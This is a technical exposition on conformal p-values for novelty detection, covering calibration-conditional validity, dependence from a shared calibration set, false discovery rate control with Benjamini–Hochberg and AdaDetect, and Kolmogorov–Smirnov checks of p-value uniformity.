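Guan and Tibshirani ranked about 250,000 network connections against the same calibration examples. Developers of most detectors likewise calibrate once and then compare every new example with the same $n$ scores. But the guarantee $P(p\le\alpha)\le\alpha$ is marginal, meaning it averages over calibration sets as well as new examples, and a developer has only one calibration set.

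Bates and colleagues imagine a company that buys an expensive set of clean examples and builds a detector on it. Marginal validity means that such detectors work on average across many companies, each with its own data, but it guarantees little about this company's detector. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) makes the same objection for clinical use, where an unlucky calibration set can leave a hospital with error rates much worse than the nominal ones.

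### The true error rate of one calibration set

If the examples are independent and the scores have no ties, we can calculate exactly how unlucky a calibration set can be. Let $G(s)$ be the probability that a new known-class example scores at least $s$. For a random known-class score $S$, $G(S)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so the calibration scores give $n$ independent uniform numbers $U_i=G(S_i)$. The largest score has the smallest $U_i$.

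Write $l=\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$. The test flags a new example when $p\le\alpha$, which happens exactly when its score exceeds the $l$-th largest calibration score. Once the calibration set is fixed, the probability of this for a known-class example is $G$ evaluated at that score, or $U_{(l)}$, the $l$-th smallest of the $n$ uniform numbers. It is at most $u$ when at least $l$ of the numbers are at most $u$, so

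$$P(U_{(l)}\le u)=\sum_{j=l}^{n}\binom{n}{j}u^j(1-u)^{n-j}.$$

This is the distribution function of a Beta$(l,\,n+1-l)$ variable. Its mean is $l/(n+1)\le\alpha$, which recovers the marginal guarantee, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{l\,(n+1-l)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}}.$$

At the 5% level, the standard deviation of the true error rate across calibration sets is about 2.1 percentage points for $n=100$ and 0.7 for $n=1{,}000$. About 12% of calibration sets with 100 examples produce a true error rate above 7.5%, compared with well under 1% of sets with 1,000 examples. Even with 1,000 examples, nearly half of calibration sets give a true error rate above 5%.

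The relative spread is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so lower levels need more data. Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 calibration examples, the true rate is very unlikely to exceed 12% when the nominal rate is 10%, but may well exceed 1.5% when the nominal rate is 1%. The Beta distribution puts the probability of exceeding 1.5% at about 3%. Only about 16 calibration scores lie beyond the 1% threshold, and their exact positions depend largely on chance.

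A user who needs a single threshold can correct for this by lowering the threshold. With $n=1{,}000$, flagging examples at $p\le 41/1001$ instead of $50/1001$ keeps the true error rate at or below 5% for about 92% of calibration sets. This correction works for one threshold chosen in advance. Procedures that test many examples together often set the threshold from the p-values, so they need a correction that holds at every threshold at once.

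### How the shared set links the p-values

The $n$ calibration scores divide the number line into $n+1$ gaps, and the p-value of a new example depends only on which gap its score falls into. The score of the first known-class test example is equally likely to fall into any of them. It splits that gap in two, making $n+2$ gaps, and the score of the second known-class example is equally likely to fall into any of these. So the second score falls into the same original gap as the first with probability $2/(n+2)$, and into each of the other original gaps with probability $1/(n+2)$.

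The same distribution results if the second p-value copies the first with probability $1/(n+2)$ and is otherwise a fresh uniform draw from the grid. The correlation between the two is therefore $1/(n+2)$. Bates and colleagues prove that $g(p_1)$ and $g(p_2)$ have the same correlation for any finite-valued function $g$ that isn't constant on the grid. Adding more examples in the same way gives a Pólya urn, a model in which every draw makes its own colour more likely next time. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* shows that the p-values of a whole test batch of known-class examples follow this model.

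For $n=1{,}000$ the correlation is about 0.001, which looks harmless. But it applies to every pair of examples, and a batch of $m$ examples has $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. The variance of a sum over the batch is

$$1+\frac{m-1}{n+2}$$

times what it would be for independent p-values. With three test examples per calibration example, this factor is about 4.

Sharing a calibration set can raise the false alarm rate of Fisher's combination test, which checks whether a batch contains any unseen-class examples. The test sums $-2\log p$ over the batch and compares the result with the values expected from independent p-values. For a large batch, the 5% cut-off lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. If the true variance is four times larger than independence implies, the standard deviation doubles, and the cut-off lies only 0.82 true standard deviations above the mean. A batch of only known-class examples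 then exceeds it 20.5% of the time.

Bates and colleagues derive the general formula. When $m$ and $n$ grow in the ratio $\gamma=m/n$, the type-I error of Fisher's test tends to

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $z_{1-\alpha}$ its $1-\alpha$ quantile. For a nominal 5%, this gives 5.8% at $\gamma=0.1$, 12.2% at $\gamma=1$ and a limit of 50% for very large batches. These figures are still averages over calibration sets. At $\gamma=3$, one calibration set in ten has an error rate above 71.7%, because an unlucky set pushes all the p-values in the batch in the same direction.

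Dividing the sum's deviation from its null mean by $\sqrt{1+\gamma}$ before comparing it with the usual cut-off corrects the average error. This correction is specific to tests of this type, and it doesn't remove the variation between calibration sets.

### P-values that hold for the set in use

Bates and colleagues propose adjusted p-values $\tilde p$ with a stronger guarantee, calibration-conditional validity. For a known-class example,

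$$P\Big[\,P(\tilde p\le t\mid\text{calibration set})\le t\ \text{ for all } t\,\Big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The inner probability is the true error rate for one calibration set, and the outer probability is over the random draw of that set. With $\delta=0.1$, at least nine in ten calibration sets give p-values that are valid at every level simultaneously, but users can't tell whether theirs is one of them. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes nonconform, a software package that offers both the standard and the adjusted p-values.

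The construction uses the uniform numbers from the Beta argument. Choose bounds $b_1\le\dots\le b_n$, which depend only on $n$ and $\delta$, such that

$$P\big(U_{(1)}\le b_1,\ \dots,\ U_{(n)}\le b_n\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The adjustment then replaces each p-value $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$, leaving a p-value of 1 as it is. At any level $t$, the adjusted test flags an example exactly when its original p-value is at most $i^*/(n+1)$, where $i^*$ is the largest index with $b_{i^*}\le t$. Its true error rate is therefore $U_{(i^*)}$, and if all the bounds hold, $U_{(i^*)}\le b_{i^*}\le t$. If no bound is as low as $t$, the test flags nothing.

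The main choices of bounds differ in where they are tight. The best known comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, and it adds the same amount to every p-value:

$$b_i=\min\left\{\frac{i}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},\ 1\right\}.$$

This is wasteful for outlier detection, where only small p-values lead to a flag. A generalised version of Simes' inequality stays much closer to the original p-values at the low end. With $k=n/2$, which Bates and colleagues recommend, it gives

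$$b_i=1-\left[\delta\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{n+1-i-j}{n-j}\right]^{1/k}.$$

For $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.1$, the two choices have the following effects.

| Adjustment | p-value of 1/1001 becomes | p-value of 25/1001 becomes | A 5% test flags examples with an original p-value up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0010 | 0.025 | 5.0% |
| Simes | 0.0046 | 0.038 | 3.3% |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 0.040 | 0.064 | 1.1% |

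(The paper says the value given here as 0.040 is above 0.1, but its own formula gives 0.040.) The last column shows the loss of power. Under the Simes adjustment, $b_{33}\approx 0.0488$ and $b_{34}\approx 0.0501$, so a 5% test on adjusted p-values is the same as a 3.3% test on the original ones. If unseen-class scores lie two standard deviations above known-class scores on a normal scale, the power falls from 64% to about 56%.

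The effective level of the Simes adjustment stays below about 3.75%, rather than the full 5%, however large $n$ becomes. Another adjustment, based on the large-sample behaviour of the calibration scores, approaches 5% but has no exact guarantee for finite $n$. Bates and colleagues combine the two by taking the smaller bound at each point and tuning the result by simulation until all the bounds hold together with probability $1-\delta$. The simulation needs only uniform random numbers and takes a few seconds for $n=10{,}000$. They use this Monte Carlo version on real data.

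Once the calibration set is fixed, the p-values of independent test examples are independent of one another, because only the randomness of that set made them dependent. Any procedure designed for independent p-values, including Fisher's test, is therefore valid with the adjusted ones for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of calibration sets. In simulated batches without outliers, Fisher's test raised too many false alarms with the standard p-values, especially in large batches, but not with the adjusted ones. The stronger guarantee requires independent examples, whereas the marginal one requires only exchangeability.

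### The share of false alarms among flagged examples

Even when a test controls its type-I error rate at 5%, far more than 5% of its alarms can be false. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 test examples come from unseen classes, and that the detector has 80% power at the 5% level. It flags $0.05\times 9{,}900=495$ known examples and $0.80\times 100=80$ unseen ones, so 86% of the 575 alarms are false.

The number of false alarms also depends on which calibration set is used. With 1,000 calibration examples, its standard deviation is about 71, compared with 22 if the p-values were independent.

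When somebody has to investigate every alarm, the share of false ones may matter more than the type-I error. The false discovery rate is the expected value of this share, with the share counted as zero if the detector flags nothing. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by letting the p-values determine the threshold. The user picks a target $q$, sorts the $m$ p-values as $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(m)}$, finds the largest $k$ with

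$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{qk}{m},$$

and flags the $k$ examples with the smallest p-values. If no $k$ qualifies, it flags nothing. The rule has a simple motivation. A threshold $t$ lets through at most about $mt$ known examples, so if it flags $k$ examples in all, $mt/k$ is a cautious estimate of the false share. The procedure flags as many examples as it can while keeping this estimate at or below $q$.

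Suppose the detector in the example is good enough to give the same 80 unseen examples p-values below 0.0008. A threshold of 0.00088 flags these 80 and about 9 known examples, so the estimated false share is $10{,}000\times 0.00088/89\approx 9.9\%$. With a target of 10%, the procedure would raise about 89 alarms, 9 of them false, instead of 575 alarms, 495 of them false.

### Why positive dependence does no harm

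Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent p-values. Conformal p-values are dependent, but Bates and colleagues show that the dependence is benign. Every test example's p-value is higher when the calibration set happens to contain more high scores. More precisely, for any known-class example $i$ and any event that remains true when p-values increase, the probability of the event given $p_i=x$ never decreases as $x$ grows. Statisticians call this property positive regression dependence on a subset.

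A short standard argument shows why it is enough. Let $R$ be the number of flagged examples. A known example $i$ contributes $1/k$ to the false share when $R=k$ and $p_i\le qk/m$, so its contribution to the false discovery rate is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac1k\,P\Big(p_i\le\frac{qk}{m},\,R=k\Big)\le\frac{q}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}P\Big(R=k\;\Big|\;p_i\le\frac{qk}{m}\Big).$$

The inequality uses only $P(p_i\le qk/m)\le qk/m$, the validity of a single p-value. Now write each term on the right as

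$$P\Big(R\le k\;\Big|\;p_i\le\frac{qk}{m}\Big)-P\Big(R\le k-1\;\Big|\;p_i\le\frac{qk}{m}\Big).$$

Larger p-values lead to fewer flags, so $R\le k-1$ is an event of the kind described above. Under positive dependence, its probability cannot rise when we tighten the condition to $p_i\le q(k-1)/m$. The subtracted part of each term is therefore at least as large as the first part of the term before it, so the sum is at most 1. Each known example then contributes at most $q/m$ to the false discovery rate, which is at most $qm_0/m$ for a batch with $m_0$ known examples.

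The bound is close to exact. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) proves that the false discovery rate equals $qm_0/m$ whenever $q(n+1)/m$ is a whole number. If unseen examples are common, $m_0/m$ is well below 1 and the procedure is more conservative than necessary. Storey's correction estimates $m_0/m$ from the number of large p-values and raises the target accordingly. In general, this correction can fail to control the false discovery rate when p-values are positively dependent, but Bates and colleagues show that it remains valid for conformal p-values.

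Weighting the calibration examples removes this protection. When the mix of inputs changes between calibration and use, a common remedy is to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. *Almost Controlled* (Lim, 2026) settles an open question by constructing cases in which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure exceeds its target false discovery rate on weighted p-values. In a selection problem with 80 calibration and 8 test examples, the rate is 1.136 times the 10% target. That case needs extreme weights, with the largest 137 times the smallest, and earlier experiments by other researchers had found no excess.

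A more conservative correction by Benjamini and Yekutieli is valid under any dependence between the tests. It divides the target false discovery rate by $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m$, where $m$ is the number of tests. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) proposes it for weighted and overlapping tests. For the 200 candidate regions in the paper's mock search, the divisor is about 5.9, which lowers a 10% target to 1.7%. With ordinary conformal p-values and a common calibration set, the paper applies the uncorrected Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10%, and its shortlist picks out the ten regions that contain a signal.

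### How many calibration examples the procedure needs

To flag $k$ examples, the procedure needs p-values of at most $qk/m$, and no conformal p-value is below $1/(n+1)$. Hence

$$n+1\ge\frac{m}{qk}.$$

With 10,000 test examples and a target of 10%, flagging 89 examples requires at least 1,123 calibration examples. Flagging ten requires 9,999, and flagging one requires 99,999. Deng and Fu express the same limit as a minimum number of flags, $\lceil m/(q(n+1))\rceil$. With 1,000 calibration examples, the procedure flags either at least 100 of the 10,000 or none. In the example above, it would therefore most likely flag nothing, even though 80 unseen examples stand out clearly.

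The need for data is greatest when unseen examples are rare. Marandon and colleagues recommend using as many calibration examples as test examples where the data allow it. This lowers the minimum number of flags to about $1/q$, or ten at a target of 10%. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (2021) studies how $n$ should grow with $m$ and includes a galaxy-detection problem of this kind, with about 3.3 million calibration examples and as many test examples.

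Randomised p-values can fall below the floor. Deng and Fu prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds if each test example has its own independent random number. Sorting the random numbers and giving the smallest to the strangest examples can break the guarantee, even with one calibration example and two test examples.

### False discovery rates for a hundred practitioners

All these guarantees for the false discovery rate also hold only on average over calibration sets. To measure the variation, Bates and colleagues simulated 100 practitioners, each with 1,000 training examples, 1,000 calibration examples and 100 test sets. Each test set had 1,000 examples, 10% of them outliers standing in for unseen classes. For each practitioner, they averaged the proportion of discoveries that were false over the 100 test sets. With the standard p-values and a target of 10%, the average across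 practitioners met the target, but many individual practitioners exceeded it. With the adjusted p-values at $\delta=0.1$, at least 90 of the 100 practitioners met the target.

They then ran a similar experiment on seven public data sets. The nonconformity score came from an isolation forest, which scores examples by how easily random splits separate them from the rest. Each practitioner had up to 2,000 calibration examples, and the test sets again contained 10% outliers. They targeted a false discovery rate of 20% and used Storey's correction. The table gives the mean false discovery rate across practitioners, with the 90th percentile in brackets, and the mean power.

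| Data set | False discovery rate, standard | False discovery rate, adjusted | Power, standard | Power, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% (22.8%) | 16.3% (19.8%) | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 | 19.4% (23.0%) | 13.1% (16.8%) | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card | 19.1% (22.8%) | 16.2% (20.2%) | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 20.2% (26.6%) | 5.2% (17.3%) | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 18.7% (28.6%) | 5.6% (17.0%) | 17.6% | 5.9% |
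| Cover | 9.9% (29.7%) | 4.4% (14.8%) | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| ALOI | 2.5% (4.8%) | 0.1% (0%) | 0% | 0% |

With standard p-values, the average is on target for every data set, but the 90th percentile exceeds 20% on six of the seven. The adjustment brings it down to about 20% or less. On Shuttle, the adjustment loses almost no detections, probably because the outliers score so high that a stricter threshold still catches them. On Digits, it loses more than three quarters of them. On ALOI, the score is uninformative, and valid p-values can't correct that.

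Testing batches recovers some of the power if the user only needs to know which batches contain outliers. Bates and colleagues grouped the test examples into batches of ten and combined the p-values within each batch by Fisher's method. In one of every ten batches, half the examples were outliers. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the power on Digits was 97% with standard p-values and 81% with adjusted ones. At this batch size, the dependence between p-values barely affects Fisher's test on average, but the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate was 14% with standard p-values and 3% with adjusted ones.

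Even a practitioner whose own false discovery rate is on target may get a bad batch, since the rate is an average over test sets. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, bound the false share in the batch at hand. Their method uses the fact that the joint distribution of known-class p-values depends only on $n$ and $m$. They simulate it with uniform random numbers and find a curve $\hat G(t)$ that, with probability $1-\delta$, lies above the proportion of p-values at or below $t$ for every $t$. If a threshold $t$ flags $R(t)$ examples, the false share is then at most

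$$\frac{m\,\hat G(t)}{R(t)}.$$

The bound holds at all thresholds simultaneously, so the user can look at the results before choosing one. But the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee fails if the user raises its target after a disappointing first run. The simple bound treats all $m$ examples as known, so it is loose when many are not. Song and colleagues tighten it by estimating an upper limit on the number of known examples.

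### AdaDetect: learning the score from the test batch

The isolation forest in these experiments learned only from ordinary examples. BCOPS gained most of its power by learning from the unlabelled test batch, but it guarantees control of each example's type-I error, not of the false discovery rate. AdaDetect, by Marandon and colleagues, both learns from the test batch and controls the false discovery rate.

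It treats the known classes as one population and proceeds as follows.

1. Split the known examples into a training part and a calibration part of $n$ examples.
2. Mix the calibration examples with the $m$ test examples, without marking which is which.
3. Train a classifier to separate the training part from this mixture. The nonconformity score of an example is its estimated probability of belonging to the mixture.
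4. Compute conformal p-values for the test examples from the calibration scores, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

BCOPS uses a second fold to guard against the classifier memorising test examples. AdaDetect instead lets the classifier memorise calibration examples to the same extent. Because the classifier treats calibration and test examples alike, the scores of calibration examples and test examples from known classes remain exchangeable. Marandon and colleagues prove that, for any classifier, the p-values then have the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires.

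If 100 of 1,000 test examples are unseen, mixing in 1,000 calibration examples lowers the unseen share from 10% to 5%. In principle this does not change the ranking, because, as with BCOPS, the scores still rise with the density of unseen examples divided by that of known ones. In practice a smaller unseen share makes this ratio harder to learn, and if the batch contains only a handful of unseen examples, the classifier may learn mostly noise.

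Marandon and colleagues compared AdaDetect with detectors that learn only from known examples, using 4,000 training, 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test examples, 100 of them novel. The average false discovery rate over 100 runs never exceeded the 10% target. With a random forest, AdaDetect found 99% of the novelties on Shuttle, 99% on KDDCup99 and 85% on the credit card data, while an isolation forest found 45%, 56% and 39%.

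On MNIST, with 4 as the known digit and 9 as the held-out one, AdaDetect with a convolutional network (a neural network suited to images) found 93% of the 9s. A detector that also used a convolutional network but learned only from 4s found 3%. The choice of classifier matters just as much, since AdaDetect with a random forest also found only 3%. To choose a classifier, a user can do a trial run of each, with the calibration and test examples together serving as the test batch, and keep the one that flags the most. The guarantee still holds because the trial run also treats calibration and test examples alike.

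Since AdaDetect tests the pooled null, a rare known class may supply most of its false alarms. Its results also depend on the random split in step 1, so a second run on the same data may flag different examples. *Derandomized Novelty Detection with FDR Control via Conformal E-values* (2023) addresses this randomness with e-values. These are non-negative statistics whose expected value under the null is at most 1, so large values are evidence against the null. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even when they are dependent, so the user can combine many random splits into one answer. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) also uses e-values to control the false discovery rate. In its comparisons, neither its e-value method nor the Benjamini–Hochberg approach is always more powerful.

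## Checking that null p-values are uniform

The proof that null p-values are uniform assumes that the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples and that neither was used to build the score. The proof doesn't show that a particular data set and program meet these conditions. Copies of one image may be in both the training and calibration sets, the program may crop live images differently from stored ones, or the calibration examples may be two years old. In each case the formula still returns a number between 0 and 1, so the fault can be detected only by examining many p-values for which the null hypothesis is true.

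### Running the check

1. Set aside $m$ labelled examples of known classes that play no part in training or calibration. They should come from the same source as the inputs the detector will face.
2. Run them through the program that will handle real inputs, and compute their p-values against the calibration set in use.
3. For each $t$ between 0 and 1, plot the share of p-values at or below $t$, written $\hat F_m(t)$. Uniform p-values give a curve close to the diagonal. A curve above the diagonal means too many small p-values, and a curve below it means too few.
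4. Count the p-values at or below the level $\alpha$ that the detector uses, overall and for each class.

The count in step 4 is needed because errors at small levels are hard to see in the plot. If the type-I error at $\alpha=1\%$ is really 3%, the curve moves by only 0.02, even though the detector raises three times as many false alarms as it should.

A detector with one calibration set per class produces one p-value per class for each example. The p-value to plot is the one for the example's true label, which is known during the check. *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) proves that these p-values are valid even conditional on the labels, whereas p-values from a pooled calibration set are valid only on average over labels. The detector bases its decision on the largest class p-value, which is never smaller than the true label's, so the curve for the largest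 p-value may lie well below the diagonal even when the detector works as intended.

### The threshold for the largest gap

The curve never follows the diagonal exactly, so the user needs to know how large a gap chance can produce. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal. For $m$ independent uniform numbers, this distance exceeds $1.36/\sqrt m$ about 5% of the time. With 10,000 check examples the threshold is 0.014, but a larger gap does not by itself show that the detector is faulty, because the threshold assumes that the p-values are independent.

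This is a mistake, because p-values computed from one calibration set are not independent. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a new known-class example gets a p-value at or below $t$, given the calibration set in use. The gap then has two parts:

$$\hat F_m(t)-t=\big[\hat F_m(t)-F(t)\big]+\big[F(t)-t\big].$$

The first part is the sampling error of the check. Once the calibration set is fixed, the $m$ p-values are independent draws from $F$, so this part has a variance of about $t(1-t)/m$. The second part is calibration noise. It comes from the chance positions of the $n$ calibration scores and has a variance of about $t(1-t)/n$, however many examples the user checks. The two parts are nearly independent, so their variances add up to

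$$t(1-t)\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right).$$

In large samples, each part behaves like a Brownian bridge, a random curve pinned to zero at both ends, multiplied by a constant. The sum of two independent Brownian bridges is again a scaled Brownian bridge, so the same 1.36 applies and the 5% threshold becomes

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac1m}.$$

For $n=1{,}000$ and $m=10{,}000$ this is 0.045, more than three times the naive value.

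It is also the threshold of the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. A p-value at or below $k/(n+1)$ means that the new score exceeds the $k$-th largest calibration score, so the distance between the p-value curve and the diagonal equals the distance between the distributions of the check scores and the calibration scores, up to a rounding difference of at most $1/(n+1)$. A user can simply run a standard two-sample test on the two sets of raw scores.

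The following table gives the large-sample probability that the naive test, at a nominal 5%, rejects a detector with no fault at all.

| Check examples per calibration example | Faultless detectors rejected |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

Fisher's combination test is affected by the same dependence, but its error rate is only 20.5% with three test examples per calibration example. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has a higher error rate because it is more thorough. It reacts to a gap anywhere on the curve, so calibration noise can trigger it in more ways.

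The naive test is still a valid test of whether the p-values from this one calibration set are exactly uniform, and with enough check examples it will correctly reject uniformity. For example, if 560 of 10,000 check examples have p-values at or below 5%, an ordinary binomial confidence interval puts the true error rate for this calibration set between about 5.1% and 6.1%. The user may therefore want to lower the threshold, but has no reason to search the code for a bug.

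### Exact results for finite samples

The 0.045 is an approximation for large samples. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, work from the exact joint distribution of the null p-values, which depends only on $n$ and $m$ if there are no ties. They find that the variance of $\hat F_m(t)$ at a grid value $t$ is exactly

$$\frac{n+m+1}{m(n+2)}\,t(1-t),$$

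which confirms the approximate sum above. They also prove a band that holds for any sample sizes. With $\tau=nm/(n+m)$ and $I_n(t)=\lfloor(n+1)t\rfloor/(n+1)$, the diagonal rounded down to the grid,

$$P\Big(\sup_t\big|\hat F_m(t)-I_n(t)\big|>\lambda\Big)\le 2\left[1+\frac{2\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda\tau}{\sqrt{n+m}}\right]e^{-2\tau\lambda^2}\quad\text{for }\lambda<1.$$

$\tau$ acts as an effective sample size and never exceeds the smaller of $n$ and $m$. In the example it is 909, so 10,000 check examples and 1,000 calibration examples carry about as much information as 909 independent p-values. Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives $\lambda\approx 0.052$, slightly larger than the approximate threshold. The band requires only exchangeable scores, so it also applies to detectors such as AdaDetect, whose scores depend on the test batch.

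The calibration noise is easy to see in the extreme case of a single calibration score, where every p-value is either 1/2 or 1. Gazin and colleagues show that the number of p-values equal to 1/2 is uniformly distributed, however large $m$ is. This is because the calibration score is equally likely to take any place among the $m+1$ scores. With 10,000 p-values, getting none equal to 1/2 is as likely as getting exactly 5,000.

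Simulation gives a sharper threshold than the formula. Each repetition draws $n+m$ random numbers between 0 and 1, treats the first $n$ as calibration scores and the rest as check scores, and records the largest gap. The threshold is the 95th percentile of this gap over many repetitions. The simulation needs no data from the detector.

The same procedure works for other measures of distance. Song and colleagues include one based on higher criticism, which divides the gap at each $t$ by a standard deviation. This gives more weight to small p-values, where the detector makes its decisions and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is weak.

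Calibration noise affects the count of rejections in step 4 too. The true error rate follows the Beta distribution given earlier, and the number of rejections is binomial once that rate is fixed. With $l=\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$, the probability of exactly $k$ rejections among $m$ known-class examples is

$$\binom mk\frac{B(l+k,\;n+1-l+m-k)}{B(l,\;n+1-l)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. (The corollary in Gazin and colleagues' supplement rounds $\alpha(n+1)$ up, which disagrees with the rest of the paper whenever it isn't a whole number.) For $\alpha=5\%$, $n=1{,}000$ and $m=10{,}000$, the rejection rate lies between roughly 3.7% and 6.5% in 95% of checks. A binomial calculation that ignores calibration noise would give 4.6% to 5.4%. The standard deviation of the observed rate is 0.72 percentage points, and checking a million examples would only reduce it to 0.69. A sharper check therefore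 needs more calibration examples.

Users can avoid calibration noise if they can generate examples at will. *Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2025) tests whether a generative model reproduces a known distribution, using a simulator to draw as many examples from that distribution as needed. It ranks each test point against its own fresh calibration set, which makes the p-values independent and the one-sample test valid. With 10,000 test points and 1,000 calibration examples for each, this takes ten million examples, too many for most labelled datasets.

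If the check examples pass the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, we can add them to the calibration set. Without ties, the test's outcome depends only on how the calibration and check scores interleave. That order is independent of where a new score will rank among all $n+m$, so p-values computed from the larger set are still uniform.

### Faults and the curves they produce

Training examples have scores that are too low, so calibrating on them pushes the whole curve above the diagonal and raises the type-I error at every level. The check detects this only if its own examples were not used for training. If they were, their scores are also too low, and the curve will follow the diagonal anyway.

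Tuning the score on the calibration set also raises the type-I error, but the increase is harder to detect. Suppose a developer sets a 5% threshold for each of 20 candidate scores on the same calibration set and keeps the score that flags the most held-out-class examples. A candidate whose threshold happens to be too low flags more examples of every kind, so it is more likely to be chosen. If the candidates are equally good and the errors in their thresholds are independent, the chosen score's true type-I error averages nearly 10% with 100 calibration examples and about 6.4% with 1,000. The effect is smaller when the candidates are similar. A faultless detector could show an observed rate of 6.4% by chance, so the check will usually miss the problem. It is safer to choose the score first and then calibrate it on examples that were not used to choose it.

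Changes in the known classes can move the curve in either direction. For example, a new scanner may make familiar digits look strange, which raises the curve and causes false alarms. If the new inputs are cleaner than the calibration examples, known-class scores fall and the curve drops below the diagonal. The detector then makes fewer false alarms than the user allowed, and a lower score threshold would catch more unseen examples at the permitted rate. The check can't reveal either change if its examples come from the same archive as the calibration set.

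Ties lower the curve and produce flat stretches with jumps between them. Ties among the highest scores reduce power, as they did for BCOPS with classifiers that output only labels. But if a third of known examples share the lowest score, they all get a p-value of 1, which doesn't affect power at the 5% level. To keep ties from hiding other faults, the user can break them at random in the check, even if the detector doesn't.

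### An artificial detector with two known classes

The table compares these faults using simulated scores. Class A supplies 90% of the known examples, with standard normal scores, and class B supplies the other 10%, with scores one standard deviation higher. The detector uses pooled calibration except in the second row, and the nominal level is 5%. The figures are limiting values as the calibration and check sets grow. With 1,000 calibration and 10,000 check examples, the two-sample threshold for the gap is 0.045.

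| Situation | Flagged, all | Flagged, A | Flagged, B | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 5.0% | 3.3% | 20.2% | 0 |
| Each class calibrated separately | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| Calibration on training examples, with scores 0.5 lower | 11.9% | 9.1% | 36.8% | 0.19 above |
| Class B grows to 30% after calibration | 8.4% | 3.3% | 20.2% | 0.08 above |
| All scores below 0 tied | 5.0% | 3.3% | 20.2% | 0.47 below |
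| All scores above 1.5 tied | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.09 below |

In the first row, the pooled check passes because the pooled p-values are uniform. About 500 of the 10,000 check examples are flagged, as they should be. But about 200 of those come from the 1,000 examples of class B, which a user who looked only at the total would miss. When class B then becomes more common, the overall error rate rises, as in the earlier 95-to-5 example.

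In the two rows with ties, the gap exceeds the threshold, but neither detector raises more false alarms than the user allowed. At the 5% level, the ties don't hurt the first detector, but they make the second useless. A two-sided test rejects both along with the invalid detectors, so the user has to check the direction of the gap and the rejection count before deciding what to fix.

Calibrating each class separately makes the check of each class less precise. Class B has only about 100 of the 1,000 calibration examples, so its observed rejection rate at the 5% level can reach about 10% by chance, even with 1,000 check examples from that class. Haroush and colleagues made a visual comparison of this kind for an image detector with 800 calibration and 200 check images per class, for which the two-sample threshold is 0.11. Testing many classes also makes chance failures more likely. If ten classes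 have no faults and each is tested at 5%, at least one fails 40% of the time, so the user should divide the test level by the number of classes.

### A useless score also passes

A random score passes all these checks because its p-values are uniform both overall and within each class, yet its power is only $\alpha$. Bansal and colleagues produce the same loss of power gradually by rotating the decision boundary of a classifier that separates two normal distributions. When the boundary has turned by 90 degrees, the classifier's scores have the same distribution for both, and the power of their test drops to 0.05, equal to its type-I error.

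The uniformity check therefore has to be paired with a measurement of power on held-out classes. Measuring power alone isn't enough either, because a detector that flags 95% of examples from held-out classes may also flag 30% of examples from known classes.

The check can pass even when the p-values are not uniform. With 1,000 calibration examples, it will usually miss a fault that raises the error rate from 5% to 6%. It will also pass if unseen-class examples are in both the calibration set and the check set, because the two sets will still match.

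### Testing a batch for change

Once the data and code have passed, the same comparison can monitor the detector in use. A batch of unlabelled inputs replaces the check examples, and a gap from the diagonal means that the batch differs from the calibration data. *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2019) uses the network's top softmax probability as the score. It tests batches because a detector for single inputs can catch more unfamiliar ones only by accepting more false alarms. A larger batch makes changes easier to detect at the same false-alarm rate.

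In the preprint of this work, Sun and Lampert (2018) calibrated five image networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced each top probability with its relative rank among the calibration values, which is a conformal p-value apart from details at the grid points. They then compared the ranks in each batch with the uniform distribution, using the one-sample threshold. This is justified because the batches were much smaller than the calibration set. With batches of 1,000, calibration noise raises a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% only to about 1.1%.

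To test detection, they fed the networks photographs of ten kinds of animal they had not learned. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test detected every batch of 1,000 images of one kind, for all ten animals and all five networks. A simpler test, which raises an alarm when the average confidence is too low, detected 20% of the blue-whale batches, 1% of the sheep batches and none of the bobcat batches.

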